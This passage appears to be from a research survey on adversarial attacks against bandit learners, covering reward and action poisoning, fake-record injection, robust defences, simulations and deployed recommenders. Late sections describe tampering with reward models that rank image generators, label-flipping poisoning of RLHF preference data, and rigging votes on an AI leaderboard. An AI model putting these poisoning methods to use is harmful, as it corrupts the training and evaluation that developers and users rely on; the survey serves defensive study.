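Suppose first that nobody attacks, and that arm A has a mean of 0.4 and arm B has 0.5. A learner whose regret is R picks A at most about R/0.1 times. Now suppose that A's mean is really 0.6, and an attacker subtracts 0.2 whenever the learner picks A. The learner sees exactly what it would have seen in the first case, so it makes the same choices. The attacker's total cost is

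$$0.2\times\frac{R}{0.1}=2R$$

and the learner loses 0.1 in almost every round. UCB's regret was about 12 in the worked example on reward poisoning, and the attack there cost about 25.

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proved this for linear bandits with the same attack budget of 2R. The argument covers learners that choose at random, as long as the attacker sees each pick. It doesn't work in the corruption model, where the adversary would have to lower A's reward in every round. That is why BARBAR can have low regret without an attack and still tolerate a large unknown budget.

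A learner that knows the attack budget C can choose how much protection to adopt, but widening its intervals to cover C adds a loss of order C even when nobody attacks. A learner that doesn't know the budget must still decide how much ordinary performance to give up. If it loses about 1,000 over a million rounds without an attack, an attack of about 2,000 can ruin its performance. To withstand attacks of up to 20,000, it must accept a loss of about 10,000 in some problems where nobody attacks.

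Wang and colleagues turned this into a rule about regret bounds. If a learner's bound has the form

$$T^{\alpha}+C^{\beta}$$

then β must be at least 1/α. The usual rate without an attack, α = 1/2, therefore requires a term of at least C². Accepting a rate of T^(2/3) would allow C^(3/2), although they did not find an algorithm with that bound.

Another proposed method makes the trade differently. The learner runs many copies of an elimination algorithm, each built for a different budget, and another bandit algorithm chooses which copy to follow. One version has regret of order √(KC)·T^(2/3). With two arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 14,000 for a budget of 1, compared with about 1,400 for phased elimination. But it stays below T until the budget reaches about 5,000, while the bound for phased elimination reaches T at about 700. The result relies on a general theorem about choosing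 between learning algorithms, which calls for some caution here because an attacker who sees which copy is running can distort the comparison between copies.

An attack that ruins UCB with total corruption of order log T exploits a learner that has very low regret when it isn't under attack. Because of the trade-off, patching UCB can't remove this weakness unless the patched version explores more, knows something about the attacker or gets information that the attacker can't alter.

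### Linear and contextual learners

When all arms share one set of weights, the attacker has the most effect by changing rewards that carry information rare in the learner's data. For example, if the app has recommended only a few distant restaurants, changing their rewards can greatly distort the estimated effect of distance.

Bogunovic and colleagues choose a small set of arms that together cover all the features, and pick each one a minimum number of times. With d features, K arms, T rounds and a known attack budget C, their algorithm's regret is of order √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)C, ignoring smaller factors. If the budget is unknown, the regret has an additional term in C². They also proved that any algorithm must have regret of at least order dC in some problems.

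In 2022, Jiafan He and colleagues achieved a regret bound of order d√T + dC for linear contextual bandits when the attack budget C is known. Their learner gives less weight to a record when it has few others about similar users and options. An attacker would therefore gain little by changing the reward from the only diner who ever asked for a distant restaurant at midnight.

The work of 2026 extends this line to harder conditions:

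- Di and Gu allow the true weights to change from round to round at an adversary's choice, while an attacker also alters the rewards. The best earlier bound was of order √(d³T) + dC, and they reduced it to d√T + dC. With ten features and a million rounds, the first term falls from about 32,000 to 10,000. For a continuous range of options, however, their method has to consider a number of options that grows exponentially with d, so it isn't practical there.
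- Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, allow noise with occasional extreme values, as in financial data. Their learner limits the influence of any reward that is far from its prediction, and the work per round doesn't grow over time. With moderately extreme noise, the term for the attack grows from dC to about dC·T^(1/6), a factor of ten after a million rounds. With ordinary noise it goes back to dC.

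Tani and Futami also give guarantees for cases where the attacker's budget is unknown. The trade-off still applies, so these guarantees can be useful only if the attack stays within some limit.

Bogunovic and colleagues showed that a contextual learner can avoid the trade-off if users and options vary enough. Their learner is *greedy*, meaning it always picks the option with the best prediction and never explores. With that variety, its ordinary picks provide data about every feature, so the attacker has no rare rounds to exploit. The learner's error after t rounds shrinks like C/t, which adds up to extra regret of order C log T, even though the learner doesn't know C. The bound becomes very large if nearly all users look alike.

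### Protecting the arms as well as the rewards

All these bounds limit the platform's loss, but a restaurant owner cares about how often the app recommends the restaurant. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that an attack can harm the owner without harming the platform.

They call a learner fair if it is more likely to choose one arm than another for a user only when that arm's true expected reward for that user is higher. Until the learner can determine which of two restaurants is better, it has to recommend them equally often. Under their assumptions for linear rewards, this requirement raises the lowest achievable regret without an attack from order log T to order (log T)².

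Suppose two restaurants are equally good for students. An attacker alters a few early rewards, so the learner wrongly concludes that one is better and recommends it to students in every later round. The platform loses nothing, so monitoring its regret wouldn't reveal the attack, but the other restaurant permanently loses those customers. Zhang and Wang proved that such an attack can work against their own fair learner for smoothly varying rewards, with a budget that grows only as a power of log T.

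The defence is again to widen the margin. For linear rewards, the learner makes on the order of C extra random picks at the start, and it increases the difference it requires before favouring an arm by a term of order C/t. It can use the round number t because the method assumes that every arm is clearly the best for some fixed share of users, so every arm keeps getting picks. The regret is then of order (log T)² + C, which is the best possible for a fair learner. The method requires a known budget, and Zhang and Wang leave the case of an unknown budget to future work.

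### Checking some of the rewards

The trade-off assumes that the learner sees only what the attacker lets through. In 2021, Rangi and colleagues studied attackers confined to rewards between 0 and 1, and proposed that the learner check some rewards at the source. A restaurant app, for example, could confirm a booking with the restaurant instead of relying on the log. They proved that checking on the order of log T rewards in expectation is enough to restore logarithmic regret, however large the attacker's budget.

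In the two-arm proof, the learner can't tell whether arm A has a mean of 0.4 or an attacker is subtracting 0.2 from a mean of 0.6. Checked rewards let it distinguish the two cases. With a gap of 0.1 and noise of 0.1, about 55 checked rewards from each arm are enough to rank the arms with a one-in-a-million chance of error. For bookings of 0 or 1, it takes about 1,400 from each. If the learner then sticks to the better arm and ignores all later feedback, the attacker can no longer influence it. A real learner doesn't know the gap in advance, so it has to decide along the way how many rewards to check.

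Rangi and colleagues also considered a fixed number of checks, B. A version of BARBAR that uses them has regret of order

$$\min\{C,\ T/\sqrt{B}\}$$

ignoring other factors. Checking 10,000 of a million rounds would therefore keep the loss to the order of 10,000 even under a very large attack. This guarantee holds only in the corruption model.

Checking works only if the attacker can't also alter the checked rewards. This condition can plausibly be met for bookings and purchases, which leave records elsewhere. It is much harder to meet for clicks, because the log may be the only record, and confirming that a click happened doesn't show whether the user was real.

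### Where the defences came from

The history only partly supports the claim that research on attacks leads to better defences. Lykouris and colleagues posted their paper in March 2018, the same year as the first attack paper by Jun and colleagues, and they cite no paper on attacking bandits in their review of related work. They were motivated by click fraud, such as a bot that repeatedly searches to trigger a competitor's advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular.

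Jun and colleagues analysed this same strategy of lowering the rivals' rewards. Lykouris and colleagues also explained that altering the rewards in roughly the first log T rounds can make an elimination algorithm drop the best arm. So their defence started from an attack, but they could work that attack out in a few lines, and the limit C/N is simple arithmetic. Gupta and colleagues then built on Lykouris and colleagues' corruption model.

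MOUCB is more directly tied to attack research, because Liu and Lai presented it in the same paper as the attack. Wang and colleagues designed their algorithms specifically for the attacker of Jun and colleagues, and adapted the trade-off partly from Zuo's work on attacks. Without this research on attacks, designers might have kept improving algorithms whose guarantees depend on the adversary moving first.

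Testing a defence against only the standard attacks can make it look safer than it is. Bogunovic and colleagues noticed that attacking from the first round works well against ordinary learners but poorly against their phased algorithm, which is most cautious at the start. They used their own proof to find a better attack, which waits until the assumed budget has fallen below the true budget.

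## Simulated attacks and what their numbers show

The constants in these theorems are often too loose to predict how much tampering an attack needs in a particular run. A simulation measures that amount for one learner, one set of arms and one horizon. It can also show that the amount is large even when it grows at a rate as slow as (log T)³.

### Two arms with fixed means

Jun and colleagues tested reward poisoning in what they called "toy experiments", with two arms whose means were 0.1 apart and noise of 0.1. Against epsilon-greedy with an exploration probability of 1/t, the attack made the learner pick the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack. Both results are close to what simple arithmetic predicts, which is about five picks of the arm that looks worse, one from its opening trial and about four from exploration.

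The runs against UCB lasted 10 million rounds. Without an attack, the learner picked the worse arm 156 times, and the formula from the worked example gives 145. Under attack, it picked the worse arm in all but 2 rounds. The theorem's upper bound is 147 picks of the better arm if the attacker's extra margin is 0.1.

The attack did so much better than its bound because the first reward change was very large. The attacker has almost no data on the target then, so it has to allow for a large error. If the learner goes back to the better arm in the third round, the attacker subtracts about 1.6 from a reward that averages 0.1. The two arms' averages are then so far apart that the learner hardly ever returns. A platform with ratings from 0 to 1 could not record a reward that low, so the figure of 2 doesn't apply to such a platform.

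These runs should agree with the theorems, because the simulated rewards came from the same model that the proofs assume. They confirm the algebra and show how loose the bounds are.

### Turning ratings into simulated users

In 2021, Liu and Lai tested action poisoning on ratings from real people, using Jester (4.1 million ratings of 100 jokes) and MovieLens 25M (25 million ratings of 62,000 films). A bandit experiment can't use such ratings directly, because the learner may pick a film that the user never rated, or pick the same film for the same user a thousand times.

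Liu and Lai kept ten jokes and the 38,432 users who had rated all of them. They then looked for six numbers per user and six per joke whose products came closest to the ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In each round the simulation draws a user u at random, and the reward for joke i is

$$r_t = x_u^{\top}\theta_i+\text{noise},\qquad \text{noise}\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.01)$$

where x_u and θ_i are the two lists of six numbers. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. They treated MovieLens in nearly the same way, with ten films and 7,344 of its 162,000 users.

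The simulated users therefore reflect real tastes only as far as six numbers can describe them, and mild random noise replaces the rest of their reactions. The rewards also follow a linear formula exactly, as LinUCB assumes. So the experiment shows how the attack works on realistic preferences when the learner's model is correct, but not what happens when the model is wrong.

The table shows how many times the learner picked the target in a million rounds, averaged over ten runs with ten arms. The white-box attacker knows the weights, and the black-box attacker has to estimate them.

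| Learner | Data | No attack | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | Synthetic | 8,681 | 981,019 | 916,141 |
| LinUCB | Jester | 16,927 | 911,677 | 875,285 |
| LinUCB | MovieLens | 13,303 | 969,119 | 887,373 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | MovieLens | 9,759 | 956,821 | 825,035 |
| Epsilon-greedy | MovieLens | 3,274 | 980,066 | 935,294 |

All of these attacks made the learner pick the target arm most of the time, but they needed many swaps. Under the black-box attack on LinUCB with synthetic data, the learner still picked other arms about 84,000 times. For at least half of those picks, the attacker shows the user the target instead, which is always a swap. Otherwise it shows the arm that looks worst, which is a swap unless the learner had already picked that arm. The attack therefore needed between about 42,000 and 84,000 swaps.

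This attack would swap 4% to 8% of a platform's recommendations. The theorem for the attack gives a number of swaps of order (log T)³, which is about 2,600 after a million rounds, so the constant factor is at least 16 here. On MovieLens, linear Thompson sampling still picked arms other than the target in more than one round in six.

The white-box attack on synthetic data needed at most 19,000 swaps, about a thousandth of what its theorem allows.

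### The price of a defence

Liu and Lai had tested their robust algorithm, MOUCB, a year earlier. Their simulation had ten arms with means from 0.1 to 1.0 and ran for 10 million rounds, with results averaged over 20 trials. The attacker could make at most 2,000 swaps, and they ran MOUCB with an assumed limit of 3,000. Under both the oracle attack and the attack that finds the worst arm as it goes along, MOUCB picked the best arm almost as often as UCB does without an attack, while the regret of ordinary UCB grew linearly.

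The defence loses a lot of reward, though this is hard to see in these results. With an assumed limit of 3,000 swaps, MOUCB has to start by picking every arm 6,000 times. These 60,000 forced picks lose about 27,000 units of reward. Without an attack, and with noise of 0.1 as in the attack simulations, UCB would lose only about 40 units over the whole run. A plot of how often each learner picks the best arm in 10 million rounds hardly shows the difference, because the forced picks take up only 0.6% of the rounds.

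The protection can still be worth having. The oracle attack would need only about 50 swaps to make UCB settle on the target, causing a loss of about 4 million. A platform that adopts MOUCB thus accepts a loss of at least 27,000 to avoid a possible loss of 4 million. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is, which the simulation can't measure.

The test was also fairly easy for MOUCB, because the assumed limit was correct and both attacks were designed to work against ordinary learners. The experiment did not include a search for attacks that exploit MOUCB's own rule. Bogunovic and colleagues later looked for such an attack on their phased algorithm.

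### Fake ratings on MovieLens

The recent experiments on fake records use a simpler kind of simulated user. In the November 2026 version of their paper on fake data injection, Zeng and colleagues took ten films from MovieLens, converted each film's ratings to 0 or 1, and averaged them. Every simulated viewer of a film then gives it a 1 with a probability equal to that average. The attacker's target was the least popular of the ten films.

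Over a million records, genuine and fake together, UCB picked the target 99.68% of the time. The result was the same whether the attacker added the fake ratings all at once or in batches of at most ten. The attacker waited until each rival had 346 genuine picks before adding any fake ratings. For nine rivals, that is 3,114 picks, or 0.31% of a million, which accounts for nearly all the picks the target didn't get. Once the attacker had added the first fake ratings for a rival, UCB never picked that rival again.

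For comparison, Zeng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who added the same fake ratings at random times. The target got only 0.02% of the picks. At a random point in a million rounds, the best film usually has many genuine ratings already, so the fake ones have little effect, as the theory predicts. A platform with limited staff should therefore check each item's early ratings most carefully.

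An average of 17.65 fake records was enough to make Thompson sampling choose the target in 99.99% of a million rounds. That figure comes from synthetic rewards with noise of 0.05, a tenth of the value that Zeng and colleagues used for ratings of 0 or 1, so it does not show how many fake records an attack on a real recommender would need.

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested attacks on a learner that starts from an old log. They counted ratings of at least four stars as 1 and the rest as 0. Their target was the film *Glitter*, which had only 11 positive ratings out of 669, and the other options were the most frequently rated films. In every run, UCB recommended *Glitter* in every round after launch.

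To get this result with ten films and a million rounds, the attack adds more than 120,000 fake records to a log that has only 50 genuine ones, five per film. In theory, a target this unpopular requires about that many, and as the horizon grew, the share of fake records that were for the target approached the predicted two thirds. The attack makes the log more than 2,000 times as long, which an operator could notice without a statistical test.

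In the same experiment, lowering the rivals' rewards was not enough. A baseline attack set the reward to zero whenever UCB picked a rival, but UCB still picked rivals in nearly half of the one million rounds, because an average reward of zero is hardly worse than *Glitter*'s 1.6%.

### Neural learners and the benefit of robust ones

Many newer contextual learners predict rewards with a neural network instead of a linear formula. Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, attacked several of them with AdvBandit, a form of context poisoning. The attacker sees the descriptions of the options and the learner's picks, but not the rewards. It trains a model to imitate the learner and uses this model to find small changes to the descriptions that would lead to a bad pick. The attacker also runs its own bandit algorithm to choose how to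 balance effectiveness against the risk of detection.

The experiments used restaurant ratings from Yelp, film ratings from MovieLens, and a collection of real and fake news articles called Disin. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds, and the attacker could interfere in 200 of them. In each Yelp round, the simulation gave the learner one user and ten restaurants, exactly one of which the user had rated below two stars. The learner earned a reward for finding that restaurant. This is a hard test for a learner, but a restaurant recommender tries to find places the user will like, not the one they disliked.

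On Yelp, the attack succeeded in 78.8% of attempts against NeuralUCB and 76.6% against Neural-LinUCB, neither of which has special protection. Success rates were lower against the two robust learners, at 58.2% for RobustBandit, a linear learner designed for corrupted data, and 53.4% for R-NeuralUCB, which gives less weight to suspect records. Over 200 attempts, that is about 107 successes against R-NeuralUCB, compared with 158 against NeuralUCB.

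The best defence stopped about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. NeuralTS, a neural version of Thompson sampling, achieved half of that improvement, with attacks succeeding 66.0% of the time. Its only defence is the randomness in its choices, which makes it harder for the attacker to predict what a small change will do.

The regret figures are harder to interpret. Averaged over the three datasets, R-NeuralUCB lost 673 units of reward in 5,000 rounds under the standard attack. A round can lose at most 1, so the 200 attacked rounds directly account for at most 200 of these. The rest comes from the learner's ordinary mistakes while learning and any lasting effect of the false descriptions. Telikani and Gandomi also report that AdvBandit was 2.8 times as effective as earlier attacks, but AdvBandit adjusted its settings during the run, while the earlier attacks used fixed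 settings. The comparison between learners is therefore more informative than the comparison between attacks.

### Tampering with the judge of image generators

Developers also use bandit learners to compare AI models. Each arm is an image generator, and each time the learner picks one, a separate *reward model* scores one more of its images. This lets the learner find the best generator without scoring every image. When the images already exist in a log, researchers call this offline evaluation.

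Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits*, studied an attacker who can read the log and slightly change the weights of the reward model before the evaluation starts. If the reward model is linear with weights w, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that keeps the best generator from being the top choice:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_j(t;\,w+\delta) > U_{\text{best}}(t;\,w+\delta)\ \text{ in every round } t \text{ after the opening trials}$$

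U is the UCB score computed with the altered weights, and j is some other generator, which may differ from round to round. Each round adds one condition. In a large reward model, the attacker can adjust thousands of weights to meet about a hundred conditions, much as a curve with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. Hosseini and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the change the attacker needs to make shrinks as one over the square root of the number of weights.

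They tested this on five image generators released between 2022 and 2024, with 30 prompts and 100 images per generator and prompt. Both reward models are available for download. One scores how well an image matches its prompt, and the other scores its beauty. The attack's success rate was between 90% and 100% for about 80% of prompts. In a synthetic test, the success rate was about 25% without any tampering, so this measure includes some of the learner's ordinary mistakes. Random changes to the weights left the success rate about the same, even when they were larger than the attack's calculated changes.

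The attack also succeeded every time against two robust bandit algorithms, including one by Lykouris and colleagues. This is consistent with their theorem, which covers a limited total change to the rewards, because an altered reward model can change every reward. In the test with 1,000 rounds, the change to the weights had a size of about 0.3. If the features have unit variance, as in the theorem of Hosseini and colleagues, each reward then moves by about 0.24 on average, for a total of about 240. That total is far more than the algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues could be expected to withstand, even though the weights changed only slightly.

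Randomly reordering half of the log before the evaluation made the attack much less successful, because the attacker had calculated δ for the original order. An evaluator could also compare the reward model's file with the published original, which would reveal tampering by a third party but not by the publisher.

A similar weakness exists when developers train language models on human preferences, the subject of *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. The training data are pairs of answers with a label for the one that people preferred. Let z be the difference between the two scores that the model gives, and s the logistic function, which turns this difference into a probability. The usual penalty for a pair is −log s(z), and an attacker who reverses the label changes it to

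$$-\log s(-z) = -\log s(z) + z$$

So reversing a label adds exactly z to the total penalty. If the scores are linear in the weights, the added penalty is too, and the attacker can calculate which labels to reverse with methods much like those for choosing δ.

Attacks on live bandits can succeed with little tampering, but the same may not be true of attacks on training with a fixed set of preferences. A bandit learner stops collecting data on an arm that looks bad, whereas a fixed set of preferences keeps its genuine labels whatever the model learns. Training that keeps collecting new comparisons of the model's own answers is closer to a bandit problem.

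### What a rating dataset leaves out

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on Yahoo's news data with a stricter method than simulating users. They took a log in which the site had chosen stories at random, and kept only the events in which LinUCB picked the story the visitor had actually seen. The clicks are then real, although with ten stories only one event in ten is usable. A researcher could also use this *replay* method to test reward poisoning by altering some of the clicks. But the visitors in the log never used a site under attack, so their behavior can't reflect one.

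On a real platform, people who keep getting bad recommendations may complain, stop booking or leave. The simulated viewer of *Glitter* returns a million times with the same preferences. The experiments also don't include a fraud team.

Delayed feedback can force an attacker to alter many more rewards. The simulations update the learner after every reward, while MSN's web servers received a new model every five minutes. Suppose a restaurant app runs UCB and 1,000 people use it between updates. When UCB goes back to restaurant A, it recommends A to all 1,000 people, and a reward-poisoning attacker has to alter up to 1,000 rewards instead of one.

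A changing list of options also hinders the attacker. In the MovieLens experiment, the attack had to deal with nine rivals only once. If a site adds ten new items a day, the attacker has to do the same work for each of them. Each new item is easy to attack at first, but the total work grows in proportion to time, so the attack no longer counts as successful in the usual sense.

The most important thing the simulations leave out is probably an operator who looks at the results. If an attack made a film site recommend *Glitter* to nearly everyone, the share of satisfied viewers would fall to 1.6%. An operator who keeps a separate check can also detect smaller losses. Suppose a restaurant app recommends A or B at random to 1% of its users, and the attacker can't alter the records of their bookings. With booking rates of 60% and 50%, about 400 users per restaurant give an 80% chance of detecting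 that A is better. That takes about 80,000 rounds, leaving more than 900,000 of the attack's million rounds.

### What a field test would need

A realistic test would have to run on a platform that agrees to it, with its usual fraud filters on. The researchers could create up to a fixed number of fake accounts and use them to try to promote an item in a small, separate part of the traffic. For comparison, they would need a matching group of users without the attack and another with both the attack and a robust learner. A random sample of recommendations in each group, recorded where the attackers can't alter it, would show how good the options really are.

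Besides counting picks, the researchers should record how many fake ratings the filters accept, how long the platform takes to notice the attack, and how many accounts and how much labour each additional recommendation takes. None of the simulations measures these. The staff who run the filters shouldn't know when the attack starts, because they would look harder than usual if they did.

Such a test could harm people who never agreed to it. Diners would get worse recommendations, and competing restaurants would lose customers. The researchers could reduce the harm by promoting a restaurant only slightly worse than the best, stopping once losses reach a limit agreed in advance, and compensating the affected restaurants. They would also have to label every fake record in a separate log, so that the platform could remove them all and retrain the learner.

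## Manipulation observed in deployed systems

Platforms have caught people faking streams and votes in large numbers, and researchers have watched sellers buy product reviews. Some people therefore have the means and a reason to falsify feedback. But those fakes distorted charts, vote totals and star ratings, none of which is a bandit learner, so these cases don't show that anyone has steered a bandit with false feedback.

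### Where bandits run

*Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses bandits to choose the thumbnail for each of billions of short videos. Each video has its own Thompson sampling learner, whose arms are a handful of frames from that video. The learner records a success for the displayed frame when a viewer plays the video and a failure when the viewer skips it.

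LinUCB, which Li and colleagues devised for Yahoo's front page in 2010, is still in use. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Target's shopping site, where LinUCB chose seven of 18 rows of recommended products and put them in order. Over almost two weeks, it raised clicks by 4.9% on the web and 2.4% in the app. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses LinUCB to decide which of ten language models should answer a request. The paper reports only benchmark results, so it is evidence of what a vendor offers but not of how the system behaves with real users.

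The fantasy-sports company Dream11 tested a contextual bandit on six million users in February and March 2025, according to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026). The bandit chose which contests to show each user.

| System | What the learner picks | Where the feedback comes from | When the choices change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google short videos | A thumbnail | Plays and skips by any viewer | In near real time |
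| Target product pages | Rows of recommended products | Clicks, on the web mostly from visitors who haven't logged in | Daily |
| Dream11 | Contests | Revenue, activity and retention | At fixed intervals |
| OrcaRouter | A language model | An automatic check, another model or the users | After each request, or never |
| MSN (2016) | News stories | Clicks reported by visitors' browsers | Every five minutes |

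The evidence on medicine is thinner. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) mentions growing use of bandit-based experiments in clinical trial design and advertising, but this general remark leaves out who records the patients' outcomes and how often the allocation changes, both of which would affect an attacker's chances. This gap matters because trials are the highest-stakes example in the argument for studying attacks.

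### What a fake visitor could do

In most of these systems, an outsider can add feedback but can't rewrite anyone else's, which fits the weaker version of the argument's second premise. But the outsider has less freedom than the fake users in the theorems, who can rate any option at any time. A visitor to Target can click only on a row the page displays. Microsoft's Decision Service accepts a reward only with the identifier of a decision it has already made, as Agarwal and colleagues explain, so it leaves little room for invented records.

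This makes a large difference to the cost. Suppose that a share q of all visits is fake, and that the fake visitors click on the target whenever they see it and never click on anything else. With genuine click rates μ, the learner sees a rate of (1 − q)μ_† + q for the target and (1 − q)μ_i for a rival. The target looks better if

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\ >\ \mu_i-\mu_\dagger$$

If the click rates are 5% and 4%, about 1% of all visits must be fake. For restaurants with booking rates of 60% and 50%, the figure is 9%. The number of fake visits grows in proportion to T, so this is not a successful attack in the usual sense. It could still be cheap on a small site. Complex, a media company that used the Decision Service, had about 35,000 events a day, and 1% of that is 350. At 1,000 requests per second, which is less than MSN handled, 1% is more than 860,000 a day. (The calculation assumes that the learner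 keeps a simple average for each option and that nobody filters the visits.)

New items are again the easiest to influence, but Google has a partial remedy. At launch, its learners knew nothing about a new frame. Han and colleagues later tested a version in which a separate model rates each frame's visual quality, and the learner starts as if it had already seen some results for frames of that quality:

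$$\alpha=\mu_B N,\qquad \beta=(1-\mu_B)N$$

μ_B is the past success rate of similar frames, N is the number of views that this prior knowledge counts for, and α and β are the starting values for the beta distribution. Suppose μ_B is 10% and N is 100. Ten fake plays then raise the estimate from 10% to 18%. Without the prior knowledge, ten plays and no skips give an estimate of 92%. Google's aim was to waste fewer views on poor frames, but the same change would blunt an early attack.

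Some systems also discount or drop old feedback. The version with quality ratings weights feedback differently by period, so it adapts faster to recent tastes. Target retrains its model every day on a moving window of recent days, so a false click drops out of the data once the window has passed. Models trained on news go out of date even faster. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on one day of MSN data and then stopped updating it, it earned 73% as many clicks the next day as a model trained on that day's data, and 46% the day after. An attacker on a news site would therefore have to keep repeating the attack.

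### Who would gain

Google picks the videos first, and its learner then chooses a thumbnail for each from that video's own frames. An outsider therefore can't use this bandit to put one video ahead of another, but a rival could still try to make it choose a dull thumbnail for a video. When Google showed random frames instead of the learner's choices, its measure of satisfying clicks fell by 1.79%, which gives an idea of the possible harm. An attack that forced the worst frame on a video would do more damage than random choice, but only to that video.

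The arms of Target's bandit are rows such as "Users also Viewed", which belong to the store. A brand might gain a little if a row featuring its products moved up the page, but that's a weak reason to attack.

The motive for manipulation is stronger when the arms belong to competitors, as in advertising or a choice among language models, because a company earns more money when its model gets more requests. Bao and colleagues also found that rewording a request changed the router's pick in 16.7% of cases, largely because the top models' scores were so close. When scores are nearly tied, a small bias in the feedback could change many picks. Their rule for settling near-ties by past averages cut the figure to 2.4%, with a small loss in benchmark score. An operator who doesn't trust the feedback can also freeze the router so that users can't influence it.

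Dream11's reward gives revenue twice as much weight as activity or retention. This makes the feedback expensive to fake, because a fake user has to spend real money.

### Accidents that resemble attacks

Agarwal and colleagues introduced several data faults they had seen in practice into MSN's training data, one at a time. For each fault, they trained a model and compared its performance predicted from the training data with its performance on clean test data. Without a fault, the two agreed to within 5%.

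| Fault | Predicted performance divided by actual |
|---|---|
| Clicks on two popular stories arrive early | 1.3 |
| Someone overrides 10% of the learner's picks | 3.0 |
| The learner's own pick leaks into the description of the options | 8.7 |
| A fifth of the browsing histories are out of date | 1.2 |
| The users' demographic data go missing | 2.4 |

Overrides do so much harm because of the way the system learns from random picks. To estimate how well a rule π would have done, it uses only the rounds in which π agrees with the recorded pick a_t, and divides each reward r_t by the probability p_t of that pick:

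$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_t)=a_t\}\,r_t}{p_t}$$

Here n is the number of records. With ten stories and MSN's exploration rate of 33%, each story other than the favourite has a probability of 3.3%, so a click on it counts as 30 clicks. This weight is correct if the learner really picked the story at random. But if the learner picks an obscure story and an editor has locked the breaking news into its place, the log records the breaking news with the obscure story's probability. A click on the breaking news then counts as 30 clicks, when it should count as one because visitors had no chance of seeing anything else.

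This resembles action poisoning, but the log doesn't credit the wrong arm. It names the right story and gives it the wrong probability.

Comparing predicted with actual performance could also reveal some attacks. This check works when the fault affects the training data but not the test data. An attacker who falsifies clicks all the time would distort both, so predicted and actual performance could still match.

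A badly chosen reward can do the same harm as an attacker. Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, wants its push notifications to produce sales, but sales data take weeks to arrive. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, studied what happens when a bandit learns from a faster signal instead. In one simulation, the signal was

$$r=Y+b_i+\text{noise}$$

where Y is the true outcome and b_i is a bias that was largest for the worst message. The bias does exactly what a reward-poisoning attacker does when it adds a fixed amount to each reward from an arm. Across individual users, the signal and the outcome were strongly correlated, at 0.77, so a routine check would have approved it. A learner that followed the signal settled on the worst message and did 50% worse than random choice.

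In Thumbtack's own data, the messages that did best on the fast signal tended to do worst on sales, with a rank correlation of −0.8. But the comparison included only five messages, and five unrelated pairs of ranks give a correlation that low about 7% of the time. Lee and colleagues treat the result only as a warning sign.

Lee and colleagues point out that a bad reward can reduce sales for weeks before anyone notices. An attacker who falsified the fast signal would have the same weeks to act, and staff would probably first suspect a poor choice of signal.

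### Reviews and streams for sale

Amazon sellers have recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups, as He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio reported in 2022. The reviewer buys the product and leaves a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price and sometimes adds a commission. Zeng and colleagues cite this finding as a reason to study attacks that promote the target. It is direct evidence that sellers have the motive and access to manipulate star ratings, but it doesn't concern a bandit.

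Buying good reviews for their own products is also the less efficient method for sellers by the standards of the theorems, which mostly favour lowering rivals' rewards. Money may explain part of this. When a seller refunds a reviewer for buying its own product, most of the price comes back to the seller. To get bad reviews from genuine buyers of a rival's product, it would have to pay for purchases that earn the rival money. A five-star review also helps against every competitor, as Zeng and colleagues note, while a bad review hurts only one. Lowering rivals' rewards is cheaper if fake accounts cost nothing, but it may not be if every review requires a purchase.

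Castle's post *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* gives more recent figures, though Castle sells protection against bots and so has an interest in the problem. In June 2026, a song briefly reached the top of Spotify's daily US chart, then dropped to fourth place after Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams that it considered artificial. Traders on the betting site Kalshi had put the song's chance of reaching number one at about 2.5%, and Kalshi paid out on the first version of the chart. Nobody has publicly shown that the people who faked the streams also placed the bets, and there is no evidence that the singer was involved.

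This wasn't an attack on a bandit either, because a chart counts streams and doesn't explore. But it shows a kind of success that the theorems don't cover. Whoever faked the streams needed the song to be first for only one day, which can take much less effort than controlling a learner for nearly the whole horizon.

Spotify found the fake streams only after it had published the chart. A bandit learning from the same streams in near real time would have acted on them at once. One that retrains daily would have given the fraud team a few hours to clean the data first.

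Castle also reports that Reddit was revoking nearly two million fake votes a day in July 2026. That figure counts failed attempts and does not show how many fake votes remained.

### Votes on AI leaderboards

Language-model leaderboards are closer to a bandit, because they collect feedback on a few options at a time. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested how dishonest voters could manipulate it, using a copy of the site's past votes rather than the live leaderboard. For most of the models tested, a simple classifier could detect with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a given model. A dishonest voter could therefore recognize a chosen model's answers and vote for them, even though the names are hidden.

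In the simulation, it took 3,127 votes to lift the fifth-ranked model to first place, but only 381 to lift another model from 129th to 125th. The lower-ranked model had 2,443 genuine votes and the higher-ranked one had 47,703, so rankings based on fewer votes are easier to change, just as a bandit's estimates are easier to change when they are based on fewer observations.

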